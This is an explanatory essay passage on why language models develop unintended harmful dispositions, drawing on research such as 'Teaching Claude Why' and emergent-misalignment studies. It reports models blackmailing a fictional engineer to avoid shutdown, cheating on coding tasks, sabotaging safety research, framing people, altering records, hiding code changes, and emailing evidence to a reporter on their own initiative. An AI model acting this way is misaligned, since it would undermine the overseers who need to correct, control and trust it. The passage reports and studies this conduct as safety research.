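Mythos Preview's uncertainty about its own nature is the best candidate for a topic that it both raises and prefers. The topic dominates the model's conversations with itself, and the model ranked tasks about AI introspection near the top. The character data may have caused both the habit and the preference. Neither the counts nor the choices show whether the model experiences anything when it chooses such a task.

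### From goblins to blackmail

Models also acquire harmful dispositions that nobody intended. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4 models were among them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
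2. Training for other purposes, such as coding, had generalised badly.
3. Safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail was largely due to a gap between Claude 4's safety training and the tests. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail tests had the model act by itself with access to tools. They suggest that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories about AI often go.

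Several results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as would be expected if safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also improved behavior, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A large set of these stories, combined with documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Marks and colleagues also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse.

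The case is good but incomplete. Good stories could reduce blackmail even if bad stories didn't cause it, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin. A more direct test would remove stories about dangerous AI from Claude's pretraining data and train again. Kutasov and colleagues also reject the first two explanations partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But they ran that experiment only on tasks designed to teach harmlessness, so it can't rule out that training on coding or other skills contributed.

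Their attempts to fix the problem are also informative. They gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took a harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the answers also reason about ethics | About 3% |
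| A larger set of those examples (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size, even though the user, not the AI, faced the difficult situation. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues didn't have Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

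In a *Nature* paper on emergent misalignment published in January 2026, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* similarly reports that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research. The proposed explanation is that cheating is evidence of a subversive or malicious character. When the training prompts explicitly asked for cheating, so that it was no longer evidence of malice, the wider misbehaviour went away.

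### How far does the comparison go?

The goblins resemble these cases in some ways. OpenAI rewarded playfulness under one personality and goblins appeared under others, just as training on insecure code changed answers unrelated to code. Prompting for the unwanted behaviour during training can also help in both cases.

Suppressing a behaviour can also leave the underlying disposition in place, as OpenAI's instruction to Codex did. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail tests, the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Kutasov and colleagues had not trained on them.

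The causes are different, however. A reward encouraged the goblins, so removing it should help. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail came from a lack of post-training examples of how to behave, so the remedy was to add them, and searching the existing data for examples of blackmail would not have helped.

A harmful act is also likely to spread to more of a model's other behaviour than a harmless quirk, if models learn what kind of character they are playing. A goblin metaphor suggests a playful writer, and playful writers may also mention trolls and raccoons. Sabotaging someone's code suggests malice, which goes with a much wider range of behaviour. I wouldn't treat how often a model mentions goblins as evidence about whether it would blackmail anyone.

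Blackmail is also harder to measure than mentions of goblins. Anyone with enough of a model's ordinary answers can count the mentions, but researchers have to think of a situation that might provoke blackmail before they can find it. After Claude's scores on the original blackmail tests improved, Anthropic tried other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change.

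A model's behaviour in an invented situation can also be role-play. In one test that Bowman describes, Claude tried to expose wrongdoing by emailing its evidence to "investigative.reporter@protonmail.net". Bowman thinks the model was probably playing along with a story, because Claude models know enough to recognise that this is no way to reach a journalist. A harmful act in such a test may therefore show how the model writes fiction about AI, and researchers need more realistic tests to find out whether it would do the same in real work.
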